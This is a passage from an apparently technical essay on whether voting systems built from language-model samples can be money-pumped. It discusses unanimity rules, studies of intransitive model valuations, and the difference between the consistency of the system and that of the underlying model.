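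The more practical objection is that keeping the status quo can mean missing improvements. Suppose one proposed change gives one committee member 10 points and takes 1 point from another, while a second change does the reverse. Unanimity blocks both, although accepting the two together would leave each member 9 points better off. In *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 reply to the earlier post, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that members would gain from agreeing on such deals in advance, and that these agreements tend to make the committee's preferences complete. If the system knows about both changes, it can put them to a single vote. When the offers arrive separately, fresh samples can't make this deal, because a sample that accepts a loss in one vote won't take part in the next. The developer would have to write the deal into the voting rule, which requires deciding how to weigh one member's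 points against another's.

### Tests of exploitability

No published experiment seems to have offered a series of trades to a voting system and compared its losses with those of a single model. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper used language models' intransitive preferences to construct money pumps against them in 2025. He also describes indices, developed for consumer choices, that measure how much money a trader could extract from someone's inconsistent purchases. A researcher could calculate these indices from a system's choices without staging any trades.

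The study by Ford and colleagues comes closest to testing a system, because it examines averages. Suppose the average valuations are $10 for a move from A to M, $10 for a move from M to B, and $15 for a direct move from A to B. If the system buys and sells at these prices, a trader can charge it $20 for the two short moves, pay it $15 to move directly back from B to A, and keep $5. The researchers compared direct and two-step valuations in 96 cases per model and found significant differences in 6 cases for Qwen 3.6 27B and 66 for Claude Opus 4.8. For every model, the average discrepancy was larger when they divided four changes into 8 or 16 small steps than when they used two steps.

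A system that votes only on which offer is better, without naming a price, is harder to exploit. The direct and two-step valuations clearly favoured opposite offers in at most 4 of the 96 cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also found that models' choices between investments rarely formed cycles across separate menus. Sellers may therefore rarely find a cycle in ordinary purchases, but they can search for one by asking many questions.

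A direct test could make the same offers to a single model, a system that holds a new vote on each offer, and a system with a stored ranking, then record the fees each one pays. It should repeat each offer to show whether losses come from random switching or a real cycle.

### The system and the model inside it

A system can resist every money pump while the model inside it remains easy to exploit. A system that uses a stored ranking or fixed scores is consistent because it reuses them, even if the samples behind them were erratic. A system that holds a fresh vote for each decision can also be much more consistent than its samples, as the section on pairwise voting showed.

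A developer who replaces the vote with a single call to save money, or uses the same model in another product, loses the consistency seen in earlier tests. Training the model on the system's answers could preserve some of that consistency, but training on separate majority answers can also teach the model the vote's inconsistencies (see the section on plurality voting).

The reverse mistake is to attribute the system's cycles to the model. In the opening example, no sample would complete the loop if its own ranking decided all three trades. A test of exploitability therefore has to specify whether the trader faces one sample throughout, a new sample at each step, or the whole system.
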